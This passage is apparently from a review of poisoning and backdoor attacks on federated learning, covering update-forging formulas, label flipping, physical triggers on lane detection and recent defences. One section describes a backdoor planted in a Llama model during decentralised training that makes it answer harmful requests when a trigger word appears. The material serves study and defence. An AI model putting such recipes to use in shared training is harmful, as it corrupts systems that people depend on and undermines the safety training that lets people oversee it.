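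*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a more targeted attack, which aims to make an industrial inspection model mistake one kind of fault for another. The attacker trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that assesses whether an image is real and matches its label. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept real pictures of one fault labelled as another, so the generator learns to produce, for example, a bird's nest on a power line when given the label "rust". The attacker needs control of a client's data and enough computing power to train both networks.

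Liu and colleagues tested this on pictures of steel surfaces, power-line faults and material textures, with 20 clients, 40% of them compromised. From round 50, the compromised clients trained only on poisoned images. On average, the final model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 84% of test images of the targeted class, and overall accuracy fell by less than nine points. Under three defences, including Krum, the average success rate was 67%, compared with 16% to 30% for three older attacks. Some test sets were tiny. The power-line set has 146 images, with as few as 20 in one class, so one image can change the success rate by five points.

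Liu and colleagues write that even experienced observers would struggle to spot the poisoned images without seeing the labels, but they didn't test this on anyone. A reviewer of training data normally does see the labels. Each poisoned image shows one fault but is labelled as another, so an inspector who knew the faults would have a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. The diffusion attack's images are correctly labelled but somewhat noisy, and a reviewer could easily attribute the noise to a poor camera.

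### Updates that stay within the normal spread

Very large forgeries are easy to filter out, so many attacks keep their forged updates within the range of variation among honest clients' updates. These attacks usually aim to lower overall accuracy.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published an early example in 2019, in *A Little Is Enough*. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the average $\mu$ of the honest updates and their standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely they spread. All the compromised clients then send

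$$\mu - z\sigma$$

where $z$ is small enough that some honest clients lie even further from the average. Suppose seven honest drones send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Their average is 1.0 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. With $z$ = 1, three compromised drones each send 0.8, which is less extreme than the honest 0.7.

The plain average of all ten values is 0.94. The median is 0.85, a trimmed mean that drops three values from each end gives 0.875, and Krum, set to withstand three attackers, selects 0.8. All three robust rules give results further from the honest average than plain averaging does, because the attackers' values are tightly clustered inside the honest range and the rules favour values that are close to others. The shift is small, but the attackers can repeat it for every parameter in every round.

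*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 10% of them compromised. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 37.1% with plain averaging and from 62.1% to 31.9% with the median. It barely changed with Krum, perhaps because two attackers were too few to form a group that Krum would select. On MNIST, an easier task, plain averaging lost only two percentage points.

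Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, considered an attacker who knows which rule the server uses and designs forged updates to defeat it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, also described attacks that work without this knowledge. In one, Min-Max, attackers push their update as far as they can in a harmful direction while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. A variant called Min-Sum instead limits the total squared distance to the honest updates.

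In all these attacks, the compromised clients work together. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this is impractical on a large scale. To control 20% of a million clients, an attacker would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, and firewalls might detect the traffic. In their XFED attack, malware makes each device act alone. The device calculates its honest update and adds a push in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how far the global model has moved between rounds, which every client can see. Once training has settled, those movements are about as large as the differences between honest clients.

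Mouri and colleagues compared the attacks on MNIST at a compromised share of 20%. Accuracy was between 93% and 96% without an attack, and the table gives the percentage points lost from there. The researchers did not run the attack by Fang and colleagues against the last four defences.

| Server's rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | XFED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
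| Plain average | 5.0 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 81.4 |
| Median | 8.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.9 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| MultiKrum | 7.7 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 5.3 | – | 25.2 | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 11.3 | – | 34.1 | 79.2 |
| FoolsGold | 2.5 | – | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | – | 8.3 | 7.4 |

SignGuard groups updates by direction and checks their size, while FLAME combines grouping with limits on size and added noise. Both are newer than the median and Krum, but the XFED attack reduced accuracy to about 14% under each of them, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Under the older rules, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. FLTrust did best because the server compares each update with one it computes from its own clean data.

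FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. It therefore worked well against attackers who coordinate but much less well against XFED, whose attackers each start from their own honest update. Against XFED, FoolsGold lost 54 points on CIFAR-10 but only 5 on Fashion-MNIST.

A reviewer looking for these attacks would find no false labels or odd images, and the forged updates look no stranger than honest ones. Nearly identical updates from several clients would be a clue, but XFED avoids sending them. The remaining evidence is the altered training software on the device, which a technician could find on a drone in the workshop.

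### Backdoors

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, planted backdoors with a technique called model replacement, which requires control over the update. It works best late in training, when honest clients change the model very little. If $G$ is the current global model, $X$ is the backdoored model that the attacker has prepared, and the server averages $m$ equally weighted clients, the attacker sends

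$$L = G + m(X - G)$$

and the new global model comes out close to $X$. Suppose a parameter stands at 2.0 and the backdoored model needs 2.3. With ten drones, the attacker sends 2.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.0. The other nine send about 2.0, and the average is 2.3. The attacker doesn't need to know the other updates, and the resulting model still does its normal job. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that one attacker who took part in a single round could make the model give the attacker's answer on all the backdoor inputs.

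Multiplying the update also makes the attack easier to notice. In this example, the attacker sends a change ten times as large as the one they want to make, and in a round with 6,500 phones it would have to be 6,500 times as large. A server can block the simplest version by limiting the size of each update, but ordinary secure aggregation hides that size from the server. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the updates in their attack on steel-surface images, the attack's success rate rose, but overall accuracy fell so much that they recommend against enlarging them.

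Later attacks are less conspicuous. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides the trigger among several compromised clients. Each client trains on images with only a fragment of the pattern, but the finished model responds to the whole pattern. A person who inspected one client's images might notice a small repeated mark but would not see the full trigger.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, gave false labels to genuine but unusual inputs, such as photographs of one airline's aircraft, without adding any artificial mark. Honest clients rarely have such inputs, so their training seldom corrects the mistake. The only visible evidence is a handful of wrong labels, which a reviewer checking a random sample will probably miss. The server's test images are also unlikely to include such inputs.

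Backdoors tend to fade after the attackers leave, because honest clients keep adjusting the same parameters. *Neurotoxin* (2022) describes a way to make them last longer by storing the backdoor in parameters that honest training hardly changes. By the time a reviewer sees the backdoor take effect, the compromised client may have long since stopped taking part, and removing that client would not remove the backdoor.

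### Two recent defences

EnCAgg, the defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed, is designed for a server that already knows at least two honest clients. In each round, the server reduces each client's update to two numbers, chosen to make the updates differ as much as possible, and plots them as a point. It looks for dense groups of points and uses the known honest clients to identify the honest group. Honest clients with unusual data may lie just outside this group, so a small neural network adds artificial points around its edge. The server then repeats the grouping, accepts the honest group and any clients that the artificial points now connect to it, and discards the rest.

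Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg, a recent defence, on CIFAR-10 against *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and UA-FedRec, an attack designed for news recommendation. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% whether 10% or 60% of clients were compromised, about the same as without an attack. FLGuardian, another recent defence, did equally well at 10% but fell below 17% accuracy at 60%.

EnCAgg can withstand attacks when 60% of clients are attackers because it relies on knowing that certain clients are honest. The theorem that attackers must be fewer than half of the clients does not apply, because it covers servers that see only the updates. People could identify honest clients, for example by inspecting two drones in the workshop before each flight. The defence would fail if one of those drones was compromised after the inspection.

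EnCAgg was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works and hides the harmful change in directions that the flat map leaves out. With 60% of participants compromised, EnCAgg reached 94.7% accuracy and plain averaging 73.1%. With 10% compromised, plain averaging reached 95.5%, so the attack did little damage even without a defence. A more skilful attacker might do more. The tests didn't include label flipping or backdoors.

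Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, took a different approach, which assumes that nobody attacks during the first 5 to 15 rounds. The server uses this period to learn how similar honest clients' updates usually are. If the similarity scores have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a client with score $s_i$ later gets the distance

$$d_i = \frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

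and the server leaves out any client whose distance exceeds a limit.

GShield was tested only against label flipping, with 50 clients, uneven data and 5% to 25% of clients compromised. At 25%, with five attack-free rounds, the model recognised 92.3% of the targeted class on Fashion-MNIST using GShield, compared with 88.8% using the trimmed mean and 80.5% using Krum. On one of two network-traffic datasets, the figure was 76.8% with GShield and less than 1% with four other defences. GShield's figure on that dataset fell to 62.3% when there were 15 attack-free rounds.

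GShield assumes that no attackers are present at the start. If some are, it may learn to treat their updates as normal. A drone operator could justify the assumption by inspecting every machine before the first round. However, a clean start only helps against attacks that change how similar the updates are. Attacks such as XFED and Min-Max try to keep that similarity within the range of honest updates, and Sameera and colleagues didn't test them.

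### Language models trained by several parties

Several parties can also train a language model together by dividing its layers among them, as in split learning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a small Llama model into four parts and gave the attacker the second, which receives only intermediate values, not the text. While the group trained the model on conversations about finance, the attacker gradually added changes, prepared in advance, that made the model answer harmful requests containing a trigger word. With the trigger, the proportion of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%, while the model's error on ordinary test conversations hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests, though the same training erased a version that the attacker had added all at once.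 Reviewing the group's entire training set would not reveal the attack, because the set contained no poisoned data.

In federated fine-tuning, clients often train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a trained language model. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after being merged with harmless ones, and evidence that poison making up 0.01% to 0.1% of a language model's original training data can survive later training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studies ordinary, centralised training and finds that the number of samples an attack needs barely changes as the dataset grows. If the same is true when the data is spread over many clients, recruiting more honest clients would not weaken the attack, and the share of compromised clients would be a poor measure of the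 danger.

### What a simulation can show

In a simulation, the researcher knows which clients are compromised, so they can count every missed attacker and every false flag. The operator of a real fleet rarely has that information. Researchers can also change one condition at a time and repeat each run to check that a result isn't due to chance. Tolpegin and colleagues ran each setting ten times.

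Simulated attacks can prove that a defence can fail, but a defence that survives has only withstood the attacks its designers chose to run, which are often few. EnCAgg and GShield were tested against entirely different attacks, so their results can't be compared. The effect of a single attack can also vary widely with the task. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, *A Little Is Enough* reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by 5 points on MNIST and 39 on CIFAR-10.

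Many of these simulations also assume a powerful attacker. The 40% share in Liu and colleagues' tests is eight clients out of 20, but in Google's keyboard training it would have been 3.4 million of the 8.5 million phones that contributed. Tolpegin and colleagues gave all clients similar data, and so did Mouri and colleagues in most of their tests, which makes honest clients' updates more alike than they would be in practice. Simulations that copy real deployments more closely could test whether the attacks still work with fewer attackers and data that varies more between clients.

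None of these experiments involved a human reviewer. An attack was called stealthy if it got past a program or if the researchers judged the images convincing. A program that compares updates can miss a bird's nest labelled as rust, which a power-line inspector might spot immediately, so these detection rates can't be used to predict how often people would catch the same attack.

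## Simulations that copy the conditions of deployed systems

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage in these simulations could happen to a working system. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that most of it could not, at least for models that train on huge numbers of phones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed the Min-Max attack, and their two co-authors worked at Google.

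### How many phones an attacker could control

In earlier experiments on untargeted attacks, the attacker usually controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so a quarter of them would be about 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or exploit a security hole in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Google's checks for tampered phones and keep rewriting the malicious code as the training tasks changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with these skills could use the same access for bank fraud or ransomware. An insider might reach a share above 10%, but would probably control the server too.

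One estimate is that attackers could plausibly compromise at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. For a keyboard app on a billion phones, those limits are still a million phones and 100,000 phones respectively, and buying the 100,000 would cost about $2.5 million. The limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of hijacked phones.

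Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated attacks at these shares. They used 34,000 clients for handwritten characters, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for classifying shoppers by their purchases. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients forge updates |
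| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwriting | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchases | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for handwriting, about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 from forged updates. The last column is hard to interpret for CIFAR-10, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

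With robust aggregation, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point at these shares of compromised clients. Simply limiting the size of each update worked about as well as MultiKrum, which compares every pair of updates and would need about 12.5 million comparisons for a round of 5,000 phones. Limiting how many examples each client may use also stopped most data poisoning, because the strongest version of that attack gave each compromised client tens of thousands of mislabelled examples.

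The results for plain averaging look better than they should because the study records the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. A forged update can be large enough to destroy the model in a single round, but the recorded figure would still be the best score from before that round. With three compromised clients among 34,000 and 50 drawn each round, an attacker is selected only about once in 230 rounds, so the model has time to reach high accuracy first. An operator would almost certainly notice that the model had stopped working and could restore a saved copy.

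Smaller losses in accuracy are harder to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy can't tell that it would have reached 85% without an attack. An operator can therefore detect untargeted attacks from ordinary performance measurements only if they know what score to expect.

### How often the server draws an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the low damage mainly by client sampling. The server draws only a few clients for each round, and many rounds contain no attacker at all. If $c$ of $N$ clients are compromised and the server draws $m$ of them at random, the chance of a round without attackers is

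$$P_0 = \binom{N-c}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

If 5 of 100 clients are compromised and the server draws 10 at random for each round, a round has a 58% chance of including no compromised client. The chance is 90% with one compromised client and 33% with ten. In a fleet of ten drones that all train in every round, a single compromised drone takes part every time, with a tenth of the weight.

Sampling doesn't reduce the attackers' average influence. Five attackers among 100 clients supply 5% of the updates in the long run, whether the server draws ten clients per round or all of them. But when it draws ten, the attackers' updates arrive in bursts. They make up 12% of the updates on average in rounds that contain at least one attacker, and honest training can repair some of the damage between those rounds.

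Large rounds are rarely free of attackers. If 0.1% of phones are compromised, a round of 50 phones has a 95% chance of containing no attacker. For a round of 6,500 phones, the size that Google used for its Japanese keyboard model, the chance is about 0.15%. Each attacker in the larger round sends only one of 6,500 updates, but this reduces its influence only if the server also limits the size of updates.

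### Backdoors among uneven clients

Those experiments covered only untargeted attacks. In March 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues published a similar test of backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 clients, and the server drew ten at random in each round. The attacker controlled between 1% and 10% of the clients and could not see honest clients' updates. Chen and colleagues also did not let the attacker enlarge its updates, because they considered this too conspicuous. The server used federated averaging with no defence.

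Chen and colleagues used two image collections (CIFAR-10 and handwriting), two text collections (news articles sorted by topic and film reviews sorted by opinion) and two tables (shopping histories and Texas hospital records). In their "practical" setting, clients held different mixes of data, slower devices did less training, and poor connections sometimes kept updates from arriving. In their "ideal" setting, clients had similar data (except in the handwriting task), equal devices and reliable connections.

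Many earlier studies report a backdoor's success rate after the final round, when it may be unusually high. Chen and colleagues average the success rate over the last tenth of training, which is 200 rounds for images and 50 for text and tables. If a backdoor worked 95% of the time after the final round but 20% of the time in the other rounds averaged, its score would be only a little over 20%. They also measure how much the success rate fluctuates and how ordinary accuracy changes.

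In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. The practical setting produced much more varied results, which the paper shows as graphs without exact scores:

- **Rare inputs**, the method from *Attack of the Tails*, worked on the hospital records at every compromised share and did little harm to ordinary accuracy.
- **Split triggers**, the method from *DBA*, did much worse on the hospital records. On the shopping histories, they reached a high success rate at one compromised share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share.
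- **Model replacement** was weak on the hospital records and largely failed on the shopping histories. It normally depends on the enlarged updates that this test ruled out.
- **Neurotoxin**, designed to make backdoors last longer, was also weak on the hospital records.

Two further attacks, CerP and A3FL, were tested only on images. In CerP, several clients prepare their poison together, while A3FL adapts during training. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on both text datasets. The stronger text attacks did little damage to ordinary accuracy, while success rates on both image datasets often fluctuated widely. Controlling a larger share of clients did not reliably help the attacker, and the success rate sometimes fell as that share rose.

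Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to random selection and the small number of attackers. But the two settings, as the paper describes them, differ only in how much the clients vary. Several attacks succeeded in the ideal setting, which has the same shares of compromised clients and the same random selection. The differences between clients, which help attackers hide, therefore probably did most to weaken the backdoors.

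The paper also puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%, and calls this almost impossible. That is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients would have at least one client selected in each of five consecutive rounds 13% of the time.

With only 100 clients, Chen and colleagues could not test a share of malicious clients below 1%, which is ten times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for phones. They left out the results for untargeted attacks. They also don't give details such as the triggers or the poisoned share, so other researchers can't repeat the tests exactly. They tested no defences and no human reviewers. A person monitoring the shopping model would have had good reason to investigate when its accuracy collapsed, but the rare-input backdoor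 in the hospital model would have given much less warning.

### What the software offers

Chen and colleagues chose a server without defences because most available software has none. They compared 14 platforms, some for running real systems and others for simulation. All 14 offer federated averaging, and five list no other way of combining updates. Eleven list no protection against poisoning.

| Platform | Developer | Listed use | Secure aggregation | Protection against poisoning |
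| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow Federated | Google | Simulation | No | None listed |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | Simulation | No | None listed |
| FATE | WeBank | Real systems | Yes | None listed |
| IBM FL | IBM | Real systems | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | Real systems | Yes | None listed |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Real systems | No | None listed |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Real systems | No | None listed |
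| FederatedScope | Alibaba | Both | No | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Both | Yes | None listed |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Simulation | Yes | None listed |
| FedML | University of Southern California | Both | Yes | None listed |
| FedLab | UESTC, China | Simulation | No | None listed |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Simulation | No | None listed |
| Flower | Cambridge | Simulation | Yes | Krum, Bulyan |

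The table may understate the protection. Nine of the eleven platforms without a listed defence support differential privacy, which hides any one person's contribution, usually by limiting the size of each update and adding noise. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the size limit was effective on its own when there were few attackers. Operators can also add defences that a platform doesn't supply. But an operator using IBM's platform or Flower could not simply switch on both Krum and secure aggregation, because secure aggregation hides the updates that Krum compares.

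### Small fleets and groups of organisations

If an attacker controls one drone in a fleet of ten, the attacker takes part in every round, and only nine honest updates dilute the poisoned one. Under federated averaging, that drone has a tenth of the weight only if every drone holds the same amount of data. In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) divided 50,000 images unevenly among ten small computers that stood in for drones. The largest share was 9,671 images, which would give an attacker in control of that computer 19% of the weight.

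The attacker can also remove honest drones from training. Sabo and colleagues disconnected up to eight of the ten computers by sending false wireless signals, and the server kept training with the rest. They did not combine this with poisoning, but with eight computers disconnected, one compromised computer would have supplied half of the updates.

An automatic defence can still work when only a few organisations take part. *Defending the Edge* (2025) simulated ten organisations that all trained in every round. The backdoor worked less than 2% of the time against the study's own defence, FeRA, even when the data was uneven, and more than 60% of the time against FoolsGold, the older defence that looks for similar updates.

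Shejwalkar and colleagues consider groups of organisations safe for a different reason. To forge updates, they argue, an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there throughout training, which contracts and professional security staff make unlikely. They did not test such an attack, but they did test poisoned data from some of the customers or patients of 50 organisations, and it had no effect even with plain averaging. That attack was untargeted, and a backdoor may need much less poisoned data.

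Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argue that hospitals are exposed because someone with routine access, such as a radiology technician, can add poisoned images without breaking in. In their example, one of 50 hospitals has 250 poisoned images among its 20,000, and these 250 make up 0.025% of the data from all the hospitals. They argue from earlier experiments that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to create a backdoor, however large the dataset.

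The hospital scenario is hypothetical, and most of the experiments that support it did not involve federated learning. Abtahi and colleagues cite one simulation with a single malicious client, in which 250 poisoned samples produced a backdoor that worked at least 60% of the time. Another study of medical images, *Secure yet fragile*, reports success rates of up to 100% under federated averaging.

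People could look for this poison at the hospital itself. If 250 of its 20,000 images are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has about a 72% chance of seeing at least one, but would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

### Fake clients

The cost estimates for phones assume that each client is a real device. As *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) pointed out, an attacker who can invent enough clients can outweigh any number of honest ones. Inventing clients also weakens the protection from sampling. If the server draws 10 of 100 vehicles each round, it selects any particular vehicle in 10% of rounds. If that vehicle invents ten more identities, at least one of its 11 will be selected in 67% of rounds. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) notes that, in practice, the attacker must not invent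 more vehicles than the traffic lane could hold.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the costs of attacking with real and fake clients. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred has the target app and real data on it. An attacker who wants 100 real clients must therefore buy 10,000 devices, while a fake client can run on any device. In a mixed attack, the attacker uses pictures from a few real clients to train an image generator, which then produces data for the fake ones.

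The tests of these attacks used CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 clients, 10% of which the attacker controlled. The table shows the accuracy lost under each aggregation rule, in percentage points.

| Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Median | Size limit | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 fake | $112 | 27.0 | 26.3 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 real, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 | 29.4 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
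| 100 real | $10,000 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

One real client made the fake ones far more effective, although it held only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three other classes. The limit on update size, which had protected models when a very small share of clients was compromised, now failed. Late in training, honest updates shrank below the limit, while the attackers kept theirs at the maximum. But the damage varied with the task, and on handwriting, fake clients at the same 10% share lowered the median's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

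Mozaffari and colleagues agree that Google and Apple can keep large numbers of fake clients out of their keyboard and speech systems. They are more concerned about apps built on third-party software and about networks of cheap devices such as traffic cameras. Recent attack papers often assume that fake clients get in easily. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), for example, assumes one fake client for every five real ones. In Mouri and colleagues' larger simulation, the server drew 100 of 10,000 clients per round, and attacks worked well against plain averaging with 1% to 30% of clients compromised. Neither study shows that an attacker could reach such shares in a system that checks identities.

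Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. A drone operator can count the fleet, but the count may not reveal an impostor. In Sabo and colleagues' tests, an attacker who had a copy of a drone's secret key could disconnect the real drone and join in its place, and the server would still list ten drones.

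## Experiments on drones and road vehicles

An attacker who has no key to a fleet and no access to its computers can still change what its cameras record. They could smear a lens or put up printed patches. According to Ottun, they could also spray chemicals on the lens, shine a laser into the camera or wear a misleading pattern.

Such tampering causes an accident through poisoning only if the fleet keeps the altered images and trains on them, the resulting model makes a wrong prediction, and the machine acts on it before another sensor, a safety system or a person intervenes. Researchers have shown that wrong predictions can steer small ground vehicles off course. But in all the poisoning experiments described here, researchers poisoned the data by editing it on a computer. None of these researchers smeared a lens, let the machine collect its own training images and then measured what the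 model learned.

The labels are another obstacle for an attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) used photographs labelled with the path that each car went on to drive, taken from its satellite positioning and motion sensors. If someone hangs a red square beside a straight road, the car records the square with a straight path, and the model learns nothing harmful. Hanging squares only at right-hand bends might teach the model to turn right whenever one appears, but Garg and colleagues did not try this.

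### Backdoors that steered ground vehicles

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues used two traffic cones as the trigger, one standing and one lying beside it, near the edge of the neighbouring lane. They pasted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images and redrew the lane markings in those images to point the wrong way. They then trained four kinds of lane-detection model, all centrally.

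On test images with the cones, clean models predicted a heading that was 1 to 3 degrees off. Models trained with only 20 poisoned images were off by 16 to 25 degrees, but were as accurate as the clean models on images without cones. Han and colleagues also tested the attack with real cones on a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned vehicle. The smaller vehicle misclassified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. The paper shows pictures of these drives but does not report how many succeeded or failed.

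A reviewer could spot the redrawn lanes, so Han and colleagues designed a second version to evade human inspection. Training software usually shrinks large images before the network processes them, and an attacker can alter a few pixels so that the shrunken image looks completely different. The reviewer sees a full-size image of a right-hand bend with correct markings and no cones, while the network receives a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand one. This version turned the predicted heading by 21 to 35 degrees. Reviewers could detect the attack by looking at the shrunken images, but Han and colleagues point out that annotation companies normally check the originals.

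*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) uses mud as the trigger. The researchers added brown speckles to 10% of the training images, shifted the lane markings sideways and loaded the resulting model onto a Jetbot, a small robot car. The car drove along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h, 20 times in each of nine conditions. The table shows how often it left its lane.

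| Camera and lighting | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirty lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level camera, normal light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

The dirt covered at most a tenth of the lens. All 180 runs used the poisoned model, so they don't show how often the dirt would also have made a car with an unpoisoned model leave its lane. The sticker results have the same gap. Repeating the runs with an unpoisoned model would have shown how much the backdoor contributed.

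The experiment that came closest to showing a car miss a pedestrian used recorded video. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a world model, a program that predicts the next few seconds of a driving scene so that the car can plan its path. After training on a small number of poisoned clips, the model predicted a clear road when the trigger, a rider in yellow, was in view, and the planned path did not swerve. No car drove that path, and the experiment did not include later sensor readings, which might have corrected the mistake.

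Researchers have also tried triggers that a reviewer would struggle to recognise in a single image. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the pattern of several nearby vehicles' movements as a trigger and tests the attack in simulation. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti as a trigger for a model that answers questions about recorded traffic scenes.

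### Misread litter and extra work for the processor

Most of the evidence on drones comes from experiments on recognising litter. *AI Robustness against Attacks in City-Scale Autonomous Drone Deployments* (Ottun, Akintola and colleagues, 2024) uses this task, and Ottun's thesis describes it in detail. In the first test, a drone filmed three pieces of litter with a thermal camera. Sunlight warms the objects, and a program infers the material from how long the heat takes to fade. The researchers then blurred some of the footage.

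| Object | Clean footage | 10% blurred | 40% blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic bottle | 62.5 s | 51.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Cardboard cup | 72.5 s | 51.1 s | 22.9 s |
| Face mask | 82 s | 38.4 s | 40.5 s |

The face mask went from cooling slowest to cooling fastest, so a program that relies on these times would confuse the materials. Steganography, which hides data in an image without visibly changing it, had no effect on the times. Ottun calls both attacks poisoning, but here they targeted a measurement rather than a model's training. The test used only one object of each kind, so it can't show how much the times vary among bottles or cups.

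The thesis reports that the attacks noticeably increased the drone's use of resources, but gives no figure. In a separate test, a Raspberry Pi ran hotter and took longer to train as more of its traffic-sign images were poisoned. Extra computing uses more energy, so the attacks could plausibly drain a drone's battery, but nobody measured the charge or flying time lost.

The second litter test was ordinary image classification. A network was trained on 2,276 photographs from TrashNet, a public collection, and then sorted the remaining 251 into six types, such as glass, paper and metal. The table gives its accuracy.

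| Share of images altered | Blurring | Hidden data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 61% | 52% |
| 20% | 53% | 52% |
| 30% | 53% | 62% |
| 40% | 60% | 67% |

The highest level of hidden data reduced accuracy the least. Ottun suggests that a small amount confuses the model, while a large amount forms its own pattern, which the model can learn. That may be right, but the thesis gives only one result for each level. With 251 test images, chance alone can move an accuracy near 60% by about six points either way, and retraining the same network usually changes the result too. Repeated runs would show whether accuracy really recovers at the highest level.

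### Poisoning ten Raspberry Pis

Ottun then used the litter photographs on the testbed of ten Raspberry Pis, which also served to test whether processor activity can reveal poisoned devices. In each round, every board made five training passes over its share of the photographs, and training stopped after five rounds without improvement. Without poisoning, the global model reached 73.6% accuracy.

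The four attacks were blurring the image, covering part of it, hiding data in it and flipping its label. Software applied all four to the stored photographs. This table gives the global model's accuracy at the lowest and highest poisoned shares.

| Attack | Poisoned share | 1 board | 4 boards | 7 boards | 10 boards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurring | 5% | 72.7 | 63.7 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
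| Blurring | 30% | 70.5 | 62.5 | 51.4 | 41.4 |
| Covering | 5% | 70.5 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 49.4 |
| Covering | 30% | 70.1 | 66.8 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Hidden data | 5% | 71.5 | 64.4 | 55.9 | 51.5 |
| Hidden data | 30% | 70.8 | 65.6 | 53.9 | 51.2 |
| Label flipping | 5% | 70.2 | 62.9 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Label flipping | 30% | 70.1 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 36.6 |

Poisoning one board lowered accuracy by between one and four percentage points, whatever the attack. An operator could easily miss a loss that small. When all ten boards were poisoned, accuracy fell to between 37% and 52%.

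The number of poisoned boards mattered far more than the share of data poisoned on each, except with label flipping. When all ten boards were poisoned, blurring 5% of the images caused a 27-point drop, and blurring 30% caused a 32-point drop. Hidden data caused a 22-point drop at either level. With label flipping, raising the poisoned share from 5% to 30% on all ten boards increased the drop by 14 points.

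Blurring a quarter of the images on four boards, 15% on seven boards or 10% on all ten corrupts about a tenth of the whole collection each time, yet accuracy was 62.9%, 53.7% and 46.3% respectively. Having some clean boards in the average may help, but the boards held random, equal shares of the same photographs, and at least three quarters of the images on every poisoned board were untouched. It is hard to see why spreading the same amount of poison across more boards should lower accuracy by another 17 points.

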